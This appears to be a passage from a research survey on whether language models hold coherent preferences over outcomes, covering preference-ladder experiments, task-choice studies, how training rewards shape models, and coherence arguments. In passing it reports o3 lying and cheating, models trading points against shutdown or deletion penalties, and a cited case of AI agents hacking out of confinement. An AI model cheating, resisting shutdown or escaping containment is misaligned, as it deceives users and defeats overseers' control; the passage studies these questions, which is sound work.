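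Continuity and completeness are hard to test with a finite list of questions. Andrews notes that continuity conditions have no content for finite collections of options. Whether a model satisfies completeness depends on what counts as a failure to choose. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, so a choice rate near 50% lowers the score. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a model is complete if it always picks something on the menu. No ordinary sampled model can meet this condition exactly, because it will occasionally write a token that names nothing on the menu.

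### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, added the restriction that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. A fixed list of outcomes lacks this restriction. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and placed each in the middle of a seven-step ladder, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above.

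Building the ladders required judging what counts as better, so the experimenters excluded categories such as jobs and books, where more of something isn't clearly an improvement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variations, human reviewers sent 35 ladders back for revision, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

Each model then chose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements, with ten trials in each order at temperature 0. This gives 3,000 curves per model, one for each pair of ladder and fixed statement, showing how often the model chose each of the seven steps. A curve passes the coherence test only if it never falls.

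On average, 59.5% of curves passed across 16 model configurations. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Picks the better of two steps | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2 | 80.1 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid, without reasoning | 98.6 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid, with reasoning | 97.5 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
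| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9 | 60.0 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4 | 58.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0 | 41.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 95.8 | 25.3 | 86.1 |

The first column shows that when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they nearly always picked the one that was supposed to be better. Disagreement with the order therefore doesn't explain why they didn't follow it when comparing the steps with something else.

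The low pass rates need not conflict with the cycle rate below 1% that Mazeika and colleagues reported, because pass rates count curves and the cycle rate counts triads. Suppose a model always picks step 3 over some statement and the statement over step 4, but prefers step 4 to step 3. These three choices form a cycle. If the model otherwise chooses consistently, this is the only cycle among the curve's 21 triads of two steps and the statement. If each of the 40.5% of curves that fail had one such cycle, the cycle rate would be about 1.9%. These triads are also harder than random ones, because two of the three options are versions of the same outcome.

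Some dips aren't cycles. If the choice rate falls from 75% at one step to 70% at the next, the model still usually prefers both steps to the comparison statement, so a ranking still fits. The Thurstonian model also allows a step with a higher mean utility to win less often. For example, against a statement with mean 0 and variance 1, an outcome with mean 1 and variance 0.25 wins 81% of the time, while an outcome with mean 1.2 and variance 2.25 wins 75% of the time. But Ajayi and colleagues report that most choice rates were near 0 or 1, so many of the dips are probably real reversals.

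A curve can also pass without showing any preference for better outcomes. If a model never picks any step of the ladder over the comparison statement, its curve is flat and passes because it never falls. This may have raised the pass rate of Opus 4.6, whose average curve is notably flat. Since 80.1% of its curves never fall but only 58.0% have a significant upward trend, at least 22% pass without a detectable trend. Some of these may be reasonable, because even the best version of a small benefit may not outweigh a large one.

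The lowest score, 10.1%, went to a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. This score isn't comparable with the others because Ajayi and colleagues took this model's preferences from log-probabilities instead of 20 recorded answers. With log-probabilities, exact ties must be rare, and an almost flat curve will usually contain a tiny dip.

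To find out whether the models respond to the ladders, the experimenters fitted a formula to 80% of the pairs of steps and statements and used it to predict the choices in the rest. They measured its accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the formula gives a higher score to a trial in which the model chose the ladder's statement than to one in which it didn't. The average was 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the steps. The shuffled result is still above 50% because the formula also accounts for which comparison statements the models are less likely to choose. The order of the steps therefore predicts choices in new pairs, even for models whose choices often violate that order.

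Reasoning raised the share of curves that passed for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, from 25.3% to 58.2% for Nano, from 54.1% to 74.3% for Mini and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the standard model. It raised the share slightly for Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super, but lowered it by almost nine points for the GLM-4.5 hybrid.

Scores also varied by subject. With reasoning, models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species but 39% on ladders about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that on contested subjects, models reproduce disagreements in their training data. But the life and species category has only four ladders, personal freedom has three, and religion, another low-scoring category, has one.

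### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models from ten providers a choice between two tasks. Each model had to name its choice on the first line and then do the task. Because the experiment tests preferences over tasks the model performs, the outcome appears in the transcript, whereas a model that picks a kayak never gets one.

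In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. At the same output length, models tended to pick the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This difference was larger for models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability. The experiment shows what models tend to choose, but no result would have been evidence against coherence, since a utility function may favour long tasks or short ones.

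Wang and colleagues tested the coherence of models' preferences using pairs of questions and pairs of occupational tasks. The 200 questions fell into ten categories, nine of them taken from Quora. The researchers wrote the tenth, "leisure", by working backwards from what models write when they can write about anything. Almost every model liked the leisure questions best. The gap between the most and least popular categories was typically over 600 Elo points, and a 600-point gap corresponds to winning 97% of comparisons.

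The questions were divided into 20 separate groups of ten, and each model chose between every pair within a group, for 900 pairs in total. These groups contained 2,400 triads that could have been cycles, and more capable models tended to have a lower rate of cycles (correlation −0.67). The occupational tasks came from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, and formed 720 pairs. To save money, the experimenters cut off each model's work on these tasks after 300 tokens, without warning it.

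The trend is weaker for models that aren't strongly influenced by position. Without the six models with the strongest position bias on the questions, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the occupational tasks, without the seven most biased models, the correlation was −0.25 and not significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from unstable values. This is reasonable if the domain consists of tasks alone, but it means part of the improvement with capability may come from a decline in position bias.

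Another way to give a choice consequences is to attach a penalty to the option a model would otherwise choose. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used a game in which a model tries to earn points but incurs a penalty if it earns the maximum number. The penalties include shutdown, deletion, restrictions on the model's abilities and reductions in computing power, and the domain is combinations of points and penalties. A model that trades off points against penalties should consistently give up points once the penalty is severe enough.

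Their classification includes combinations of model and penalty with no trade-off, and others with a weak trade-off that they label unstable. Having no trade-off is consistent with a utility function, because the function may depend only on points. Instability is evidence against coherence if the model switches back and forth as the penalty gets steadily worse. Instability is also a reason to doubt that a model's statements about shutdown reflect a fixed exchange rate between shutdown and anything else.

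### Why the consistency scores disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how each design deals with the order of the options. A model that always picks whatever comes first would get very different results:

| Experiment | Result for a model that always picks the first option |
|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | A choice rate of 50% for every pair, which equal utilities fit exactly, but with the lowest possible decisiveness |
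| Ajayi and colleagues | All 3,000 curves pass because they are flat at 50%, but none has an upward trend |
| Wang and colleagues | About 25% of triads are cycles, because a random order determines each choice |

A single coherence score can therefore be misleading. The cycle rate detects a habit in the third experiment, but to detect it in the other two, we need to look at decisiveness in the first and the upward trend in the second.

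Position bias also depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pick the second of two equally attractive questions about 84% of the time, but the first of two equally attractive occupational tasks about 76% of the time. A correction that works for short questions may therefore increase the bias for long task descriptions.

The experiments also seem to disagree about whether more capable models are more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that they are, but Ajayi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, and that Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This is partly because the studies that found a trend compared models ranging from weak to strong, whereas the clearest evidence against it comes from three sizes of one recent model. Ajayi and colleagues also point out that developers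 often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes size a poor guide.

A likely reason Llama 3.1 8B does so well on the ladders is that the ladder test and the cycle test measure different behaviour. A model can have few cycles among 500 very different outcomes and still make mistakes when comparing seven versions of the same outcome with something unrelated. The range of models can't explain Llama's result. Testing the same models on random triads and ladders in the same prompts would show how much of the conflict comes from the outcomes and how much from the scoring, but no experiment has done this yet.

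### Whether a preferred reward leads to better work

All these experiments infer preferences from a model's choices between options. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the same preferences affect how well a model performs. The utility function must then cover both which options a model chooses and what it does to bring about an outcome.

One study fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, in four domains. In three of them, the outcomes were saving some number of people from a given country, people of a given religion, or animals. In the fourth, the outcomes were political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and domain. Some of this accuracy may come from a simple preference for saving more lives.

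The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's work won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Panels of three AI judges compared 8,400 pairs of texts without seeing the promised outcomes. If the utilities worked as incentives, the judges should have preferred the texts written for the higher-ranked outcomes.

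They preferred those texts only 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant improvement. A larger difference in utility between the two outcomes didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

Other changes to the prompt did affect quality, so the judges were able to detect differences:

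| Version expected to win | Compared with | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome from the top third of the ranking | Outcome from the bottom third | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort | The same prompt without that instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |

The effort instruction produced a significant improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. But when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the judges preferred the resulting text to one written with no outcome at stake only 40.5% of the time. The models therefore didn't simply ignore the promise in the prompt.

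Equal quality for good and bad rewards can be consistent with utility maximization. If a model has no aversion to effort and values both outcomes at least slightly, it should do its best for both. But such a maximizer should write better when something valuable is at stake than when nothing is. Zhou and Ackerman found no such improvement, even when the prize was saving a thousand human lives, although the effort instruction showed that the models could do better. A model that behaves this way is not maximizing expected utility if it values the outcomes, believes the offer and can improve its chances by writing better.

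That conclusion still depends on the model believing the offer. A model may treat the sponsor as fictional, or fail to connect the quality of its text with its chance of winning. The poorer work for harmful causes doesn't show that the models believed the offer. Zhou and Ackerman deliberately chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and a trained reluctance to help could lower quality even if the models didn't believe the sponsor was real.

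The result seems to conflict with another finding by Mazeika and colleagues. They asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. However, naming a painting is still a choice between outcomes, even without a list of options, while writing a better essay is a way to obtain a preferred outcome. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their refusals and their donation advice, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

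## Whether training gives models preferences over outcomes

Experimenters impose an outcome map on a model when they count every history in which it chooses the kayak as the same outcome. Training might produce such a map on its own. If developers score a model only on results, the model could come to treat all histories with the same result as equally good.

### What each kind of training scores

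Developers usually begin with next-token prediction. They give the network a history from existing text and adjust its parameters to raise

log π(a | h)

where a is the token that comes next in the text. They do this first with enormous amounts of ordinary text and then, in supervised fine-tuning, with a smaller set of good replies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats both stages as imitation.

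Suppose the training text answers the toy model's question with "Yes" 80 times and "No" 20 times. A model that writes "Yes" with probability 0.8 gets an average score of −0.500, the highest possible. Raising the probability to 0.99 lowers the score to −0.929, even if "Yes" is the right answer every time. The best policy copies the frequencies in the text, mistakes included. The score also doesn't depend on what the model's tokens lead to, because the next history comes from the text whatever the model predicted. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) studies a way to imitate whole sequences instead of single tokens, but the model is still trained to match what people wrote.

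In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare complete replies to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, then train the chat model to earn high rewards while staying close to a reference model. The reward is for the text of the reply. If a reply says "We close at seven" and a customer later finds the door locked before then, the rater won't have marked the reply down for the error unless they knew the opening hours.

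Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as sums, or code that must pass tests. The online book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the updates depend on whether the answer is correct, and that most developers do without a learned reward model here. For the question "What is 17 × 24?", the three methods treat two correct replies differently:

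| Training | What gets a score | Difference in score between "408" and "The answer is 408" |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Each token, given its history | Depends on how often the text uses each wording |
| Human feedback | Each complete reply | Depends on which one raters prefer |
| Verifiable tasks | The final answer | None |

The checker in the last row is an outcome map with two outcomes, correct and incorrect. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes what such a map leaves out when an agent makes phone calls for a user. The agent shouldn't keep calling someone who doesn't answer, should respect business hours, and should complete any required authentication. Rewards for results can't express these rules, and breaking them often makes the agent look more successful. Li and Shi therefore reward the outcome but also penalize violations along the path.

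Other developers also score more than the final output. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) allows a reward to depend on partial outputs, and *rePIRL* (2026) uses expert examples to learn rewards for intermediate reasoning steps.

Even when the reward depends only on the final answer, the penalty for departing from the reference model depends on every token. Harvard's *Regressing Rewards* (2026), a set of course slides, gives the formula for the best policy, which multiplies the reference probability of each reply by exp(reward / β) and rescales. Suppose the reference model works out the right answer in 15% of its replies, guesses it in 5% and gets it wrong in 80%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty weight of β = 0.5, the best policy works it out 48.7% of the time, guesses it 16.2% of the time and gets it wrong 35.1% of the time. Correct answers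 become much more common, but working it out is still three times as common as guessing. Both routes earn the same reward, so the ratio between them comes from the text that the reference model learned to imitate.

### Why a trained model need not maximize its reward

A training reward changes a model's parameters, and the model no longer receives it once training ends. The model may have learned to aim for the reward, or it may have learned habits that happened to be rewarded.

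Suppose a checker for a multiplication problem accepts any reply whose last number is 408. A model that always passes could be aiming for the correct product, aiming for the checker's approval, or following a multiplication procedure with no aim. If the answer key had a mistake, a model that was aiming for approval and knew about the mistake would give the key's wrong answer. The other two would not. To tell those two apart, we might see whether the model takes extra steps to check its work when an error is likely.

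Training also reinforces only replies the model produces. If the highest-scoring reply has a probability of 10^−12, and that probability doesn't rise during training, a million samples have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it. The trained policy can therefore be far from optimal for its reward.

Some systems choose by comparing predicted outcomes, as a chess program does when it searches for the best move. A chat model might have learned to do something similar internally, but we can't tell from its training reward whether it has.

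The phrase "reward hacking" tends to obscure this. In *steve2152's Shortform*, Steven Byrnes agrees that lying and cheating by OpenAI's o3 model is bad, but wonders why everyone calls it reward hacking. The term usually means getting a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend. A model that cheats a user after training gets no reward for it, although it may cheat because similar behaviour earned a reward during training.

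### What the implied reward predicts

The entropy proof gives every sampled model an implied reward, based on the log-probabilities of its replies, so having one isn't evidence that a model has preferences over outcomes. But a particular model's implied reward might predict which answers people consider better.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters. They had the implied reward pick the better of two replies on a benchmark called RM-Bench, without training the model any further. For comparison, they included reward models that developers had trained for the purpose, and methods that ask the same Qwen model to judge the replies. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

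| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork, a trained reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B, a trained reward model | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Asking Qwen whether a reply is correct | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

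An average of 70.2% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the implied reward carries information. It ranks first overall because of chat, where it leads the others by more than 13 points. It ranks last of the four in maths, and does no better than chance on the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard. The result also doesn't show how much comes from pretraining, because the developers of this Qwen model had already trained it to follow instructions.

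The implied reward also changes with the prompt. Li and colleagues gave the model instructions suited to academia, business, literature and art, or entertainment, and tested each version on pairs of replies from all four fields. On the academic pairs, the reward was higher for the preferred reply 76.9% of the time with the academic instructions, but only 30.4% of the time with the entertainment instructions, so the ranking must have changed in at least 46% of those pairs. This sensitivity to instructions is useful in an assistant, but it means the reward isn't a fixed function of the answers.

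Li and colleagues interpret the implied reward as an estimate of what the writers of the training text were trying to achieve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this interpretation, including that the text consists of nearly optimal expert demonstrations. But internet text comes from many writers with different aims, some of whom write badly. Li and colleagues themselves say that replies that are frequent in the training data tend to get higher rewards.

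Since many rewards fit any policy, they prove a bound only on comparisons between two replies. The implied and true probabilities of preferring one of them differ by at most

α × H × ε ÷ 2

where α plays the role of β, H is the length of a reply, and ε is the largest error in the log-probability of any token. With α = 1, replies of 100 tokens and errors of at most 0.01, the bound is 0.5. The implied reward could then give a 25% chance to a preference whose true probability is 75%.

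In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a maths model on its own implied reward. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The gains ranged from 1.4 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, to 10.7 points on Minerva.

Some of the improvement, which looks like evidence that the model had a hidden goal of answering correctly, may simply come from suppressing unlikely continuations. The reward for a reply is its log-probability, and the penalty for departing from the original model had a weight of 0.01. If α is 1, the best policy raises the original probability of each reply to the power 101 and rescales, which puts almost all the weight on the replies that were already most likely. In the example Li and colleagues print, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a short solution. Li and colleagues describe their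 results as initial and warn that the method could reinforce a model's biases.

### When the implied reward is about words

If the implied reward reflected a preference over answers, rewording the answers shouldn't reverse that preference. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the log-ratio reward, which compares a model's probabilities with those of a reference model. They built explicit reward models from the same networks by adding a component that outputs a score, and trained both kinds on the same preferences.

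In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred replies were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected replies were four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked all of these correctly. When the experimenters paraphrased the replies, the explicit models still ranked them all correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right.

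Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit rewards had almost completely reversed the preference. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how training changes token probabilities. Raising the probability of one word can lower the probability of others that fit in the same place, including synonyms. Training on agreement therefore produced a preference for particular words of agreement. The networks contained the information needed to recognize a paraphrase, since the explicit models used it.

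The effect is less extreme with ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with one to eight billion parameters on preferences between chat replies. The implicit rewards were less accurate than the explicit ones when the test replies were paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, but about as accurate or more accurate on maths and code.

In another of their experiments, models had to find a route through a network of points that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, yet the same models never generated a correct route. For example, if training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to 100 in a trillion, the route's implicit reward is β × log 100, or 4.6β, but the model still almost never writes it. A high implicit reward for an outcome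 therefore doesn't mean that the model will produce it, just as models' stated choices don't predict how hard they work.

One can also fit a reward to a trained model's outputs. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) does this for models trained on human feedback, with a larger penalty when the fitted reward ranks a toxic reply above a harmless one. The penalty is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. Because of it, if the fitted reward favours harmless replies, that is partly a product of the method.

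### Pressure towards coherence

Models might also develop preferences over outcomes because inconsistent preferences put them at a disadvantage. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts Shah's point that every behaviour maximizes some utility function, but says the relevant question is how likely different behaviours are. Coherence can make some patterns of behaviour more likely than others without making any of them impossible.

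She adds that coherence is about how behaviour fits with what happens inside an agent. In her example, two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple in it agrees.

Grace also describes a software assistant that agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to add morning classes for a total of $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $1 more than it first agreed to and can't attend the morning classes. Some utility function over sequences of purchases fits these choices perfectly. But if the assistant internally weighs money against gym access, and does so inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

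Pressure on an agent to become more coherent could come from its own efforts, from the people or selection processes that create it, or from competition with more coherent agents. For chat models, the clearest source is the developers, who can retrain a model whose choices they dislike.

Which preferences the pressure removes depends on what they are about. Grace mentions a creature that will give fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays but only ten on other days. Its preferences are consistent, so it has no internal reason to change. But if its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the creature then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them could have done better, and the owner has a reason to change it. Similarly, a chat model that recommends whatever the user mentions first has consistent preferences over histories, but a developer who thinks word order shouldn't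 matter will want to retrain it. In such cases, the restriction on the preference domain comes from what the developer cares about.

Grace suggests that the pressure toward consistency may be weak, because humans still make inconsistent choices in Allais's puzzle after hundreds of thousands of years. The argument also doesn't clearly apply to a creature that only tends to behave in certain ways, so we need separate evidence that a chat model has preferences.

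### Whether training removes preferences for going in circles

In 2026, a critic of Shah's post argued that training supplies the missing restriction. The critic used the example of a money pump, in which someone pays a cent for each swap in a circle of apples, bananas and cherries. These trades make sense if the person values going in circles. The critic argued that reinforcement learning would eliminate this preference in almost any environment where reward depends on later outcomes, because strategies that go in circles would earn less reward. The critic also argued that evolution eliminated such preferences in animals in the same way.

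Training discourages going in circles when doing so lowers the score. If every step multiplies the final reward by 0.9, three wasted steps reduce it to 73%, and training favours a policy that avoids them. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer regardless of the reply's length, going in circles doesn't lower the score until the model runs out of space. In Li and Shi's example, calling the same person repeatedly may even raise the score. Training also doesn't directly remove circular preferences among options that it never presents.

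One replier divided the argument into two steps. The first is to show that outcomes matter to the agent, and the second is to show that a highly competent agent to which outcomes matter will behave dangerously, for example by seeking power. The second step doesn't establish the first, because an agent could be extremely competent at satisfying a desire to avoid all planning and act at random. He agreed that training can support the first step, and that developers already train models on outcomes, especially with RLVR. He strongly expected future powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but said that no theorem guarantees this and that the lack of a guarantee matters for alignment.

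Part of the remaining disagreement was about what "coherence arguments" means. Another participant wanted the term to cover the whole case, including the effects of training. The replier used it only for the claim that agents that are good at steering towards outcomes will act like utility maximizers, and treated a prediction about how developers will train their models as a separate claim.

The replier also imagined a class of teenagers trading in a pretend stock market. They care only about making the prices show numbers they find funny, not about how much play money they end up with, so they leave many chances for easy profit. The objection was that these students would soon run out of money, and more coherent traders would set the prices. That is reasonable for markets, but it assumes that money determines who can keep trading. Training selects for whatever the reward measures, which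 may be results, wording or a rater's approval.

Shah's position is closer to the critic's than the dispute suggests. In an earlier discussion with Kosoy, he wrote that deep reinforcement learning would probably lead to strongly goal-directed systems.

The critic also cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a real case of AI systems hacking their way out of confinement. According to the critic, agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this.

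A multi-step hack is evidence of preferences over outcomes because most of its steps are useful only as means to later ones. An agent that abandons a failed approach and tries another with the same aim is treating different histories as ways to reach the same result. A description of that result may then predict the agent's actions in fewer bits than a list of the actions, as "win at chess" does for a chess program.

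A successful attack doesn't show which outcome the agents preferred, if any. They might have been pursuing access to the systems, a high score or a completed assignment, or they might have been continuing patterns from descriptions of attacks in their training text. An experimenter could offer agents a high score that requires no hacking and see whether they hack anyway. The experimenter could also offer an equally effective method that breaks no rules, to test whether the agents prefer some methods over others.

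The attack also doesn't test whether an agent's preferences among several outcomes are consistent. A person can plan a whole chess game around checkmate and still prefer the train to the bus, the bus to the bicycle, and the bicycle to the train.
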